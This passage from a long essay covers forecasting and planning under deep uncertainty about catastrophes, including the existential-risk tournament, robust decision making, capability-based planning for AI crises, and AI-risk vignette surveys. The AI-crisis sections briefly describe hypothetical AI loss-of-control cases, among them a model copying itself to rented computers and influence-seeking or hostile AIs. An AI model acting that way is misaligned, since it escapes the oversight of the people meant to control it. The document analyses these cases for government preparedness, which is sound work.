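Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that usually change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. They left out countries such as Iceland, whose future as a non-nuclear state was too easy to predict. Even so, change was uncommon. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

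Specialists did well at forecasting which countries would go nuclear. Their average Brier score was 0.034 on the scale from 0 to 1, against 0.057 for well-educated non-specialists. Someone who gave every country the same average chance would have scored about 0.08. When specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were right 51 times out of 66, compared with 46 out of 83 for non-specialists. The specialists therefore did more than raise the alarm about everything in their field.

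Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage over non-specialists. They scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups did better than someone who gave every border the same average chance, but their errors grew about two and a half times as fast as those in the nuclear forecasts. If that growth continued, after slightly more than 50 years their forecasts would be no better than giving everything a 50% chance. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear engineering gives forecasters firmer principles to work with than political science does.

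The data are thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so a forecaster who thought a country had a 3% chance of going nuclear had to say zero. All the nuclear successes involved India, Pakistan or North Korea. The specialists still had an advantage when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb. The study refutes the claim that nobody can ever forecast 25 years ahead, but it provides little evidence about how often people can.

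### The existential-risk tournament

Forecasting the end of civilisation is harder still, because if it happens there may be nobody left to score the forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, tried to work around this problem with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They forecast disasters up to 2100, along with many nearer events that the organisers could score much sooner.

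Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

The organisers paid participants for persuading others, hoping that debate would narrow the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had changed the other's views much. Participants who later commented on the announcement complained of slow written exchanges and hasty notes, so a better format might have changed more minds. The experts may also have been unusual, since about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the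 effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

By mid-2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. They published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

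The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. They would do badly at predicting sudden breaks in a trend, which people assessing catastrophes often want to know about. Still, someone who wants the government to pay for expert forecasts should be able to show that those forecasts improve on these rules.

The forecasters made their clearest mistakes about technology. They expected too much of green technology: superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. They expected too little of AI. The tournament included three standard tests of language models, covering mathematics problems (MATH), academic subjects (MMLU) and the understanding of long texts (QuALITY), as well as the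 International Mathematical Olympiad. This is how likely each group had thought the results that AI achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events given a 2.3% chance should sometimes happen, so one such event does not prove that the forecast was bad. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of bad forecasting, but they probably count for less than four separate mistakes, because a forecaster who misjudged the general pace of AI would have gotten all four wrong.

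### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI had been moving earlier for years. In 2022 and again in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task and when labour would be fully automated. Between the two surveys, the median answer moved from 2060 to 2047 for the first question and from 2164 to 2116 for the second.

Researchers' answers also depended on the question. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question could shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as a year of news had done. In the 2023 survey, the two medians were 69 years apart. Some of this gap may reflect the time businesses would need to adopt new machines, but it is unlikely that most respondents firmly believed adoption would take two generations. The surveys are useful as a history of what researchers thought, but they give much weaker guidance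 on dates.

Researchers' forecasts of AI progress were still too cautious at the end of 2024. A survey that December asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem as prominent as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set that carries a million-dollar prize for each solution. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow.

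The survey appears in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done well by expecting what the company heads promised within six months to take six to eighteen months.

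Todd's own forecasts erred in the same direction. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts on the same panel, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast AI progress, had the leading company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, though overall AI has progressed 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

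Other forecasts held up better. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The median was about 12 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The survey's respondents were more accurate about FrontierMath for 2025 than most of Todd's fellow panellists were for a date a year later, so not all forecasters made the same mistake.

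Todd's account also gives some support to the claim that forecasters learn. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. Todd had also misread how test scores rise, treating a move from 10% to 12% as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%, when 10% to 20% would have been closer. After correcting both errors by the end of 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts. One person's account of improvement is weak evidence, but Todd could find the errors only because the earlier forecasts contained numbers and dates.

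### Too few catastrophes to count

Critics of forecasting can accept most of this record and still doubt that it applies to catastrophes. Checking whether events that a forecaster gives a 1% probability happen 1% of the time requires many such forecasts. Even if the 1% figure is right, the probability of seeing no events falls below 5% only after about 300 independent forecasts, and no forecaster will ever have that many independent chances to predict a global catastrophe.

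Tetlock's 1997 questions show how much forecasters' scores can depend on one event. He also asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while non-specialists gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists earned the better scores. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues admit that nobody can tell whether the annual risk in those years was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war.

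The Brier score also distinguishes poorly between very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores would be 1.96 and 2.00, even though the first forecaster's probability was a hundred times higher. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such events. It is −ln(f) when the event happens, where f is the forecast probability, so the two forecasters would score 4.6 and 9.2. This gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a remote danger, but there are still too few events to score.

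Another way round the shortage is to trust the long-range forecasts of people who do well on short-range questions. The organisers of the existential-risk tournament had hoped to do this, but they found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The accuracy scores therefore do not help settle the disagreement. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

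Small probabilities also may not always express a stable belief. In a related survey of the public, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who used percentages. A member of the Institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the organisers and expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still turn an estimate of 1% into one of 0.01%.

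Forecasters reply that governments have to act on some view of the odds anyway. On expected cost alone, a ministry that refuses to spend £20 million to prevent £1 billion of damage has acted as if the chance of the disaster were below 2%, even if its officials say nobody can know the probability. Forecasters would rather officials wrote the figure down, so that colleagues can challenge it and later officials can revise it. Mellers and colleagues similarly argue that people's beliefs about unprecedented events already underlie policy, whether or not anyone expresses them as numbers.

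This argument works well against officials who think they can avoid judging probability by not mentioning it, but less well against critics who fear that a number will give officials a false sense that they understand a danger. A refusal to spend implies at most an upper limit on the probability officials have in mind, and they may have refused for other reasons, such as a tight budget. Writing down a figure makes the assumption visible but doesn't make it accurate. A government that asked the tournament's participants about human extinction by 2100 would still have to choose between the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1%, and the scores so far give it no basis for believing one group over the other.

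## Choosing plans that hold up across many futures

A government that cannot tell whether to believe the experts' 6% or the superforecasters' 1% can still ask whether its plan would work either way. Some analysts start by looking for the conditions in which each available plan would fail. They then ask how likely those conditions are, and a rough answer is often enough.

### Testing the plan before predicting the future

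Suppose a city has to decide how high to build a flood wall. Its engineers would normally first estimate how high the river is likely to rise over the next fifty years, then choose the wall with the lowest expected cost. If they disagree about future rainfall, they have to settle that dispute first or recommend a wall that only some of them think is right.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out a different method, robust decision making. To plan a flood wall, engineers would propose several designs and simulate each one in thousands of possible futures, with different amounts of rainfall, building and upkeep. They would then look for what the failures had in common. A high wall might fail only when the city neglects it, in which case a lower wall with guaranteed funding could be safer. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Institutional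 Decision-Making Heuristics* also uses flood walls as its example, and adds that the first results may suggest designs nobody had considered.

Lempert and colleagues look for a robust plan, one that satisfies both people who disagree about the future and people who disagree about what counts as success. They therefore score each plan on several measures of welfare.

Wack and his successors at Shell usually worked with a handful of stories. Lempert and colleagues object that any small set of stories is bound to be wrong, and that scenario planners have no systematic way to compare one policy with another. They would have a computer generate anything from hundreds to millions of futures. (They use "scenario" for one future combined with one plan.)

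### Finding where a plan breaks

Their main example was how to keep economic growth from ruining the environment during the twenty-first century. They used a simple simulation that divides the world into a richer North and a poorer South. No plan that fixed environmental policy in advance did well across the whole range of futures.

The researchers then tried a plan called No Increase, which set ten-year targets to stop pollution from growing and adjusted policy each year to meet them. It did better, so they had the computer search for the future in which it did worst. In that future, cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as it had in the past, and the plan's targets stayed in place while the southern economy collapsed.

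The revised plan, Safety Valve, kept the targets but relaxed them whenever the cost in either region passed 1% of annual output. It matched No Increase in most futures and did much better when economies grew fast and pollution was slow to fall. A computer search then found a future in which this plan failed too. Cutting pollution was again expensive, so Safety Valve let it rise, and the pollution caused waves of epidemics. Even the best available plan did badly in that future. The team suggested that better public health might help, but their simulation could not represent it.

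As a last test, RAND experts proposed surprises that might defeat the plan. They suggested a leap in clean technology, an epidemic that doubled death rates for twenty years, and a generation that lived in virtual worlds and did not care about nature. None weakened the case for Safety Valve much, although Lempert and colleagues admit that a better exercise would probably have produced a surprise that did.

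This kind of search is an attempt to prove the plan wrong, so a plan that survives it deserves more trust. But the computer can search only the futures its model can produce. Lempert and colleagues considered using International Futures, a much more detailed model of the world economy, but decided against it. Its equations assume that markets keep working throughout the century, so it could not show whether a policy would prevent their collapse. Anyone testing plans against a catastrophe has to check first that the model can produce that catastrophe.

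### Signposts for changing course

Safety Valve works partly because it includes a signpost, an observation that planners use to decide when to change course. Its signpost is the annual cost of meeting the targets. The idea comes from Assumption-Based Planning, a method that James Dewar and others at RAND developed and the US Army has used. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, take some actions to make a good future more likely and others to limit the damage from a bad one, and choose signposts that would show an assumption failing. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) likewise recommends building ways to change course into the policy from the start.

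Lempert and colleagues warn that leaders can pretend to be flexible to put off a hard decision. A government can make such delay harder by fixing in advance what it will measure, what level will trigger action and what that action will be. It also needs enough time to act after it sees the signpost. If infections double every three days and the figures arrive two weeks late, there are already about 25 times as many infections as the figures show.

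### A worked example of regret

To compare plans, Lempert and colleagues use regret, which they take from the statistician L. J. Savage. If L(j, f) is the loss from plan j in future f, then

regret(j, f) = L(j, f) − the smallest loss from any plan in future f

Imagine that a health ministry is choosing between three plans for the next pandemic. The flu plan relies on influenza vaccines and drugs. The general plan pays for testing, protective equipment and spare hospital staff. The worst-case plan buys expensive equipment designed for an engineered virus. The table shows the loss from each plan in billions of pounds, including the cost of the plan itself, with the regret in brackets. (All the figures are invented.)

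| Plan | Influenza | New coronavirus | Resistant bacterium | Engineered virus | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu plan | 1 (0) | 9 (5) | 9 (4) | 30 (24) | 24 |
| General plan | 4 (3) | 4 (0) | 5 (0) | 10 (4) | 4 |
| Worst-case plan | 8 (7) | 8 (4) | 8 (3) | 6 (0) | 7 |

Under Savage's rule, the ministry chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. This is the general plan, which is never more than £4 billion worse than the best choice. A more cautious ministry might minimise its largest loss instead. It would then choose the worst-case plan, which never loses more than £8 billion, and would pay for that protection in the other three futures.

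Neither rule uses probabilities, but the ministry can still work out which probabilities would change its mind. Compared with the general plan, the flu plan saves £3 billion if the next pandemic is influenza. It costs an extra £5 billion, £4 billion or £20 billion in the other three futures, an average of £9.67 billion if they are equally likely. The flu plan therefore has the lower expected loss only if influenza is more than about 3.2 times (9.67/3) as likely as the other three combined, which means a probability above about 76%.

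An adviser who puts the chance of influenza at 30% and one who puts it at 60% should therefore both choose the general plan. The threshold above which the flu plan is better depends on how the remaining probability is divided. It is 57% if the remainder all goes to the resistant bacterium and 87% if it all goes to the engineered virus. An adviser who thinks influenza is less than 57% likely can reject the flu plan however the remainder is divided.

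A rough probability can be enough to choose between policies in real cases too. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe a study by Robalino and Lempert of whether governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. The study used 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent possible futures. The tax and subsidy together did better than the tax alone if great damage from climate change and departures from the textbook economic assumptions about learning and economies of scale were each at least moderately likely. Such a departure could occur, for instance, because people learn about a new technology by using it. Officials could use this result without agreeing on an exact figure for either probability.

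Lempert and colleagues did a similar calculation for the Safety Valve plan, which had high regret in 51 of the 2,278 futures they sampled. The plan that did best on average in those 51 futures would be a better choice overall than Safety Valve only if each of the 51 were nearly ten times as likely as each of the others.

At odds of ten to one, these 51 futures have a combined probability of 510/(510 + 2,227), or about 19%. Someone who sees a one-in-four chance of conditions like these should therefore reject Safety Valve. When the team allowed for surprise advances in technology, the odds needed to reject it fell to about five to one, or a combined probability of 12%.

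### Planning for capabilities

Defence planners reached a similar position without thousands of simulations. Davis explains in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* that for about four decades the Pentagon sized its forces against one or two detailed wars. This shortcut worked because the Soviet Union was such a large and varied threat that forces able to fight it could do most other things. In the 1990s planners switched to simultaneous wars against Iraq and North Korea, with assumed dates and warning times. Writing soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Davis thought planners had begun to treat these illustrative scenarios as the real future.

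In capability-based planning, planners list many possible conflicts, work out what tasks the armed forces might have to carry out in them, and test each task under many conditions. One task on Davis's list is halting an invading army quickly, preferably within 100 km. Davis reports that air power could do this alone only if several favourable conditions held together. The invaders would have to advance slowly and give up after losing about 1,000 armoured vehicles. The defenders would need to overcome enemy air defences within a day and have at least 100 capable aircraft ready at the start, each destroying four or more vehicles a day. Commanders get a description of when the force succeeds and when it doesn't, instead of a single score.

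Tagarev and Ivanova describe the same change as a move from a single dominant scenario to a set of capabilities that can meet every challenge in a chosen group. RAND has since combined the two methods. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) applied robust decision making to choosing which mix of munitions to buy.

Planners still need concrete scenarios, because people plan more seriously and creatively when a case seems real. They also need a budget. Davis insists that planning for many threats must not mean unlimited spending, and gives an invented scorecard that divides each purchase's effectiveness by its cost. A $50 million package of small bombs scores far higher than a $2 billion command and surveillance package, even though the second is somewhat more effective.

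### A trial on AI crises

Sarma and colleagues proposed borrowing this approach from defence to prepare for AGI. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues tried it on a small scale in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). They argue that governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, as Britain's risk register does, but that nobody can estimate the likelihoods well enough for advanced AI. Asking what a government would need in a given crisis is easier. For example, officials could work out who would notice if a powerful AI model copied itself to rented computers today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers they would need to shut the model down.

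The team chose four classes of threat. Within each class, they sorted scenarios by three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers:

| Class of threat | Questions that separate the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Is the AI capability in few hands? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? Does AI act without human approval? |
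| AI and biological threats | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Is the capability in few hands? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the capability in few hands? Does AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations for each of the four classes, or 32 possible scenarios. The actual collection is slightly smaller; the paper gives its size as 28 in one place and 29 in another. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team kept the most severe one. It aimed for the most varied set of scenarios rather than the most likely.

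They also listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, raters first answer three yes-or-no questions, which Mengesha and colleagues call gates:

- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
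- Necessary: would the response fail without it?

If a capability is not applicable, the raters leave everything else blank. Otherwise they score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. The scales are coarse because a few raters cannot reliably make finer distinctions.

A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its aims. Under each rule, a capability's priority is the share of scenarios in which it passes the test:

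| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | it changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and nothing could replace it |
| Worst case | it passes the load-bearing test and the scenario is existential |

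("No-regret" does not refer to regret in Savage's sense here. Another capability might have helped more.)

Priorities kept much the same order under most of the rules. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top almost every time. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios and containing AI systems already in use passed in 32%, the highest share. Coordination seems to help in almost any crisis but is rarely decisive, whereas containment sometimes is.

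If the result holds up, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two cheap first steps: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and reviewing the government's contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

The threats also differed in how much advance preparation they needed. The gap between what a government would need and what it could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. This is plausible, since governments already have institutions for disease and computer security. Some loss-of-control scenarios also required 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all of them would work only 28% of the time.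 Four containment capabilities were needed only in existential scenarios, so a government that wanted to prepare for the worst case would have a short list to consider.

These results are provisional. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. No government has faced most of these crises, so many ratings are informed guesses. Rating the other 52 capabilities could change the order completely.

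The agreement between the rules is also weaker evidence than it appears. Four of the five count a capability as helpful if it is at least partly effective. Anything that passes "do no harm" also passes "no-regret", and anything that passes "worst case" also passes "load-bearing", so the rules in each pair were likely to give similar rankings. The other rule has a stricter standard of effectiveness, and it was the one that changed the order. Counting scenarios also favours broadly defined capabilities, since "mobilising institutions" is of some use in almost any emergency.

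Davis and Lempert would also want the ratings to include the price of each capability, which is needed to divide a budget, and signposts for when to invest. The ratings include neither, although Mengesha and colleagues recommend revising the whole exercise when agreed warning signs appear. The trial does show that a small team can set up such an assessment, and that the main constraint is the raters' time, because 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios make 1,820 cases, each with up to five judgments.

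### Whether robust plans are too costly or too timid

A robust plan usually does somewhat worse than a specialised plan in the future that planners expect. In the pandemic example, the general plan loses £3 billion more than the flu plan if influenza comes. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, treat this as the price of insurance. They define robustness as accepting a slightly worse expected result in return for a much better one in the worst cases. If influenza were 80% likely and the other futures equally likely, the expected loss would be £4.0 billion under the flu plan and about £4.5 billion under the general plan. The ministry would pay roughly £0.5 billion on average to reduce its largest possible loss from £30 billion to £10 billion. Many governments would accept that, but they would need at least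 rough probabilities to estimate the average cost.

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared several decision rules in a simulation of a lake that changes, perhaps irreversibly, once pollution passes a threshold unknown to the decision-maker. Three different definitions of robustness led to similar plans. Robust plans could be preferable to the plan with the best expected result, but only when the uncertainty was deep enough and there were enough options to choose from.

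Robust planning can also be too cautious. Lempert and colleagues concede that it suits people who want to avoid heavy losses, but not an entrepreneur who would rather risk everything for a fortune. For governments facing catastrophes, the greater danger is settling for a plan that is adequate in almost every future but fails in the one that matters most. Comparing plans by regret can hide this failure, because if every available plan ends in disaster, none is much worse than the best and all have low regret. Planners should therefore look at losses as well as regret, and look for new plans if every existing one fails in some future.

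### Whether the choice of futures smuggles in probabilities

A deeper objection, from Mogensen and Thorstad, is that saying a plan does well in "most" futures requires counting the futures, and counting them equally resembles giving them equal probabilities. But advocates of robust planning say that nobody can give reliable probabilities under deep uncertainty.

The pandemic table shows how much this can matter. If the ministry averages the losses over the four futures, the general plan wins, with an average loss of £5.75 billion against £12.25 billion for the flu plan. But if its analysts know influenza best, they might write ten versions of that future, with the same losses in each, and only one version of each of the others. The flu plan then wins, with an average loss of £4.46 billion against £4.54 billion. The analysts have in effect given influenza a probability of 77%, though nobody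 has argued for that figure.

Savage's rule avoids this problem, because a plan's largest regret is the same whether a future is listed once or ten times. The result still depends on which futures the analysts include, however improbable, and which plans they consider. Suppose a fourth plan would prevent all losses from an engineered virus but lose £20 billion in every other future. Its largest regret is £19 billion, so the ministry would not choose it. But adding it raises the general plan's largest regret from £4 billion to £10 billion, so the ministry would switch to the worst-case plan, whose largest regret is still £7 billion, because of a plan it had rejected.

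Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why planners should settle for a plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best robust one. The choice of plan can depend on where planners set the standard. If the ministry accepts any loss up to £5 billion, the general plan is good enough in three futures and the worst-case plan in none. If it accepts losses up to £8 billion, the worst-case plan is good enough in all four and the general plan still in only three. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a defence based on approval voting, in which voters may support as many candidates as they like. Futures take the place of voters, and each counts in favour of every plan that does well enough in it. They also think the objection about hidden probabilities may have an answer.

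Mengesha and colleagues accept that their collection of scenarios implicitly gives some futures more weight than others. They compared it with five possible worlds that the British government had described for 2030. Every scenario fitted at least two of those worlds, but most fitted a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress. A government that expects slow progress could give those scenarios less weight, but it would then be relying on a forecast again.

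Lempert and colleagues prefer to bring in probabilities at the end, when only a few uncertainties still affect the choice, and to ask how far the probabilities would have to move to change the decision. Officials can then argue about one threshold instead of dozens of separate estimates. But the threshold still depends on which futures were sampled. The ten-to-one odds for Safety Valve are based on the assumption that all the futures in which it fails are equally likely to one another, and that the same is true of the remaining futures. If the team had sampled more futures in which cutting pollution is very expensive, the plan might have failed in more than 51 futures and looked less safe.

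## Short vignettes, long narratives and the baseline they set

A computer model defines each future exactly, as a row of numbers, but people who discuss catastrophes involving advanced AI mostly use labels such as "AI-driven war". One adviser may take this to mean a false alarm that leads two nuclear powers to fire on each other within minutes. Another may be thinking of a ten-year arms race that ends in an invasion. If the first gives AI-driven war a 2% chance and the second gives it 15%, they may still agree on how likely each of these scenarios is and differ only in what they mean by the label.

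A vignette, which may run from a paragraph to a few pages, can prevent this misunderstanding by making one possibility concrete, so that readers all rate roughly the same thing. Writing one can also test an abstract worry. Someone who believes that AI could bring down democratic government, for instance, should be able to describe at least one plausible way this could happen.

### Testing a worry by writing it down

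The *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) is a collection of such stories from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The organisers wanted to check that abstract views, especially claims that AI could cause human extinction and proposals for keeping it safe, could be turned into plausible, concrete stories. Writers draft a story, ask other people how realistic it is, revise it, and repeat until few objections remain.

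Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, invited people to a two-day online workshop and gave examples of useful objections. A critic might ask whether the American government would have acted by that point in the story, or how and why twenty countries had agreed not to build a certain kind of AI. Participants needed neither literary talent nor realistic views to begin with. Kokotajlo hoped they would leave with a better understanding of their own beliefs.

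A story that survives this process has no step that its critics could show to be implausible, which is a fairly low standard. The critics may share the writer's mistaken assumptions, or they may get tired. A story can also be very unlikely even if every step is plausible, like the epidemic that needed ten steps in a row. Failed stories can be more informative, because if several people who take a danger seriously all get stuck at the same step, either the danger is less plausible than they thought or nobody understands that step well enough. AI Impacts had no systematic way of choosing which futures to write about, so the number of grim stories in the collection is not evidence of how likely a grim future is.

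### A survey with five descriptions

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent short descriptions of five scenarios to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, 75 of whom replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity had died out or permanently lost most of its potential, and to say how likely each scenario was to have been the cause.

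| Scenario | Description |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of those people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future |
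| War | People start or fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI |
| Misuse | Somebody causes the catastrophe by misusing AI on purpose, outside a war that AI brought about |
| Other | Anything else |

The median answer for each of the five described scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but respondents disagreed a lot. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant that they had answered at random.

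Since the respondents had all read the same descriptions, more of this disagreement is probably real than if they had seen only labels. But the descriptions were sometimes ambiguous. If a war would have happened without AI, but AI weapons turned it into an existential catastrophe, it fits the description of war. It also seems to fit the description of misuse, which excludes only wars that AI brought about. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios could overlap. A reader also complained that one question combined the risk of using too much AI with the risk of using too little. One of the researchers replied that combining them was reasonable, but that the instructions should have made this clear.

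"Other" had the highest median, at 20%. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in public. Kaplan and Garrick's row for everything not on the list would have been the largest in this table. This result is useful to vignette writers because it suggests where new vignettes are needed. A planner who prepared only for the five described scenarios would, by these researchers' own estimate, have missed a good part of the danger.

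All of these percentages are conditional on the catastrophe that the survey told people to assume. A researcher who thinks an AI catastrophe is 50% likely and one who thinks it is 2% likely could both answer 10% for war. The first would then put the chance of a catastrophe through war at 5%, and the second at 0.2%.

### What a baseline does to a rating

Writers of vignettes often make a similar assumption without pointing it out, because a two-page story has no room to explain how the world reached its starting point. They describe that world once for the whole set and call it the baseline, meaning the background conditions that every scenario assumes.

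A baseline can also be a reference case with which analysts compare the scenarios. For example, a health ministry might measure each imagined epidemic against an ordinary winter. The ministry doesn't need to believe that next winter will be ordinary. If it has misjudged how many people die in an ordinary winter, its estimates of the extra deaths will all be wrong by the same amount, but the probabilities of the epidemics won't change.

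Background conditions do affect the probabilities. If B is the baseline and S is a scenario built on it, then

P(S) = P(S given B) × P(B) + P(S given not B) × P(not B)

Someone who rates a scenario after reading the baseline is estimating P(S given B). Suppose the rating is 10% and the baseline itself has a 40% chance of coming about. The scenario then has a 4% chance of happening by that route. It may also happen in a world unlike the baseline. If its chance there is 2%, that adds 0.6 × 2%, or 1.2%, for a total of 5.2%. (These figures are invented.)

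People who forget the condition can rank risks in the wrong order. For example, a scenario rated at 10% looks more likely than a disaster with an 8% overall chance, even though the rating implies an overall chance of only 4%.

Any error in the baseline also carries over to every rating in the set. If the baseline's chance is really 20%, all the scenarios are half as likely by that route as the analysts thought. Adding raters or averaging their ratings won't reveal the mistake, because everyone starts from the same baseline and so errs in the same direction. The order of the scenarios within the set doesn't change, so a shared baseline is good for comparing them with one another but poor for comparing them with anything else.

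### Thirteen stories on one baseline

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* states a baseline, so readers can see these effects in a real case. The report covers catastrophes caused by people's decisions about how to use very powerful AI, rather than by an AI acting against its operators. Martin started from the survey by Clarke and colleagues (misdated in the report to 2019), read all the comments on "other" scenarios, and sorted the possibilities into new categories. Three of these categories (war, totalitarianism and decay) contain thirteen short stories in total.

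The stories assume that AI will advance gradually enough, over years, for the human organisations using it to remain the main actors. They also assume that AI will be obedient or limited enough that misuse is a bigger concern than AI with goals of its own. Someone who gives the first assumption an 80% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first holds, should give the baseline a 40% chance, the figure in the example above. People who expect an abrupt transition to superintelligence would give the baseline a much lower chance, which would lower every rating in the report for them.

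Martin then describes the baseline world, roughly ten to twenty years ahead. People use AI in almost every activity, and factories in rich countries run with hardly any workers. Regulation is haphazard. The great powers have built up large stocks of autonomous weapons, and most people expect superintelligence within a decade. These details help readers picture the setting, but they make the exact baseline less likely than the two assumptions alone. A careful reader has to decide which details a given story needs. For example, a war story may depend on the weapons, but a story about unreliable medical advice doesn't.

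In the story "Catalytic Conflict", a Russian AI monitoring system malfunctions during a military exercise and sets off a false alarm. NATO strikes first, and the fighting escalates to nuclear weapons. In "Misaligned Metrics", no company can keep its technical lead, so many of them rush out cheap and unreliable products. Medical AI makes wrong diagnoses, welfare offices rely on badly designed software, and propaganda makes it hard for anyone to find accurate information.

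Martin meant to score each scenario from 1 to 10 for plausibility (how likely it is, given the baseline) and severity (how likely it would be to cause an existential catastrophe). "Misaligned Metrics" gets 7 for plausibility and 2 for severity. Martin says the scores come from first impressions and intuition, and are meant to show which scenarios deserve more research.

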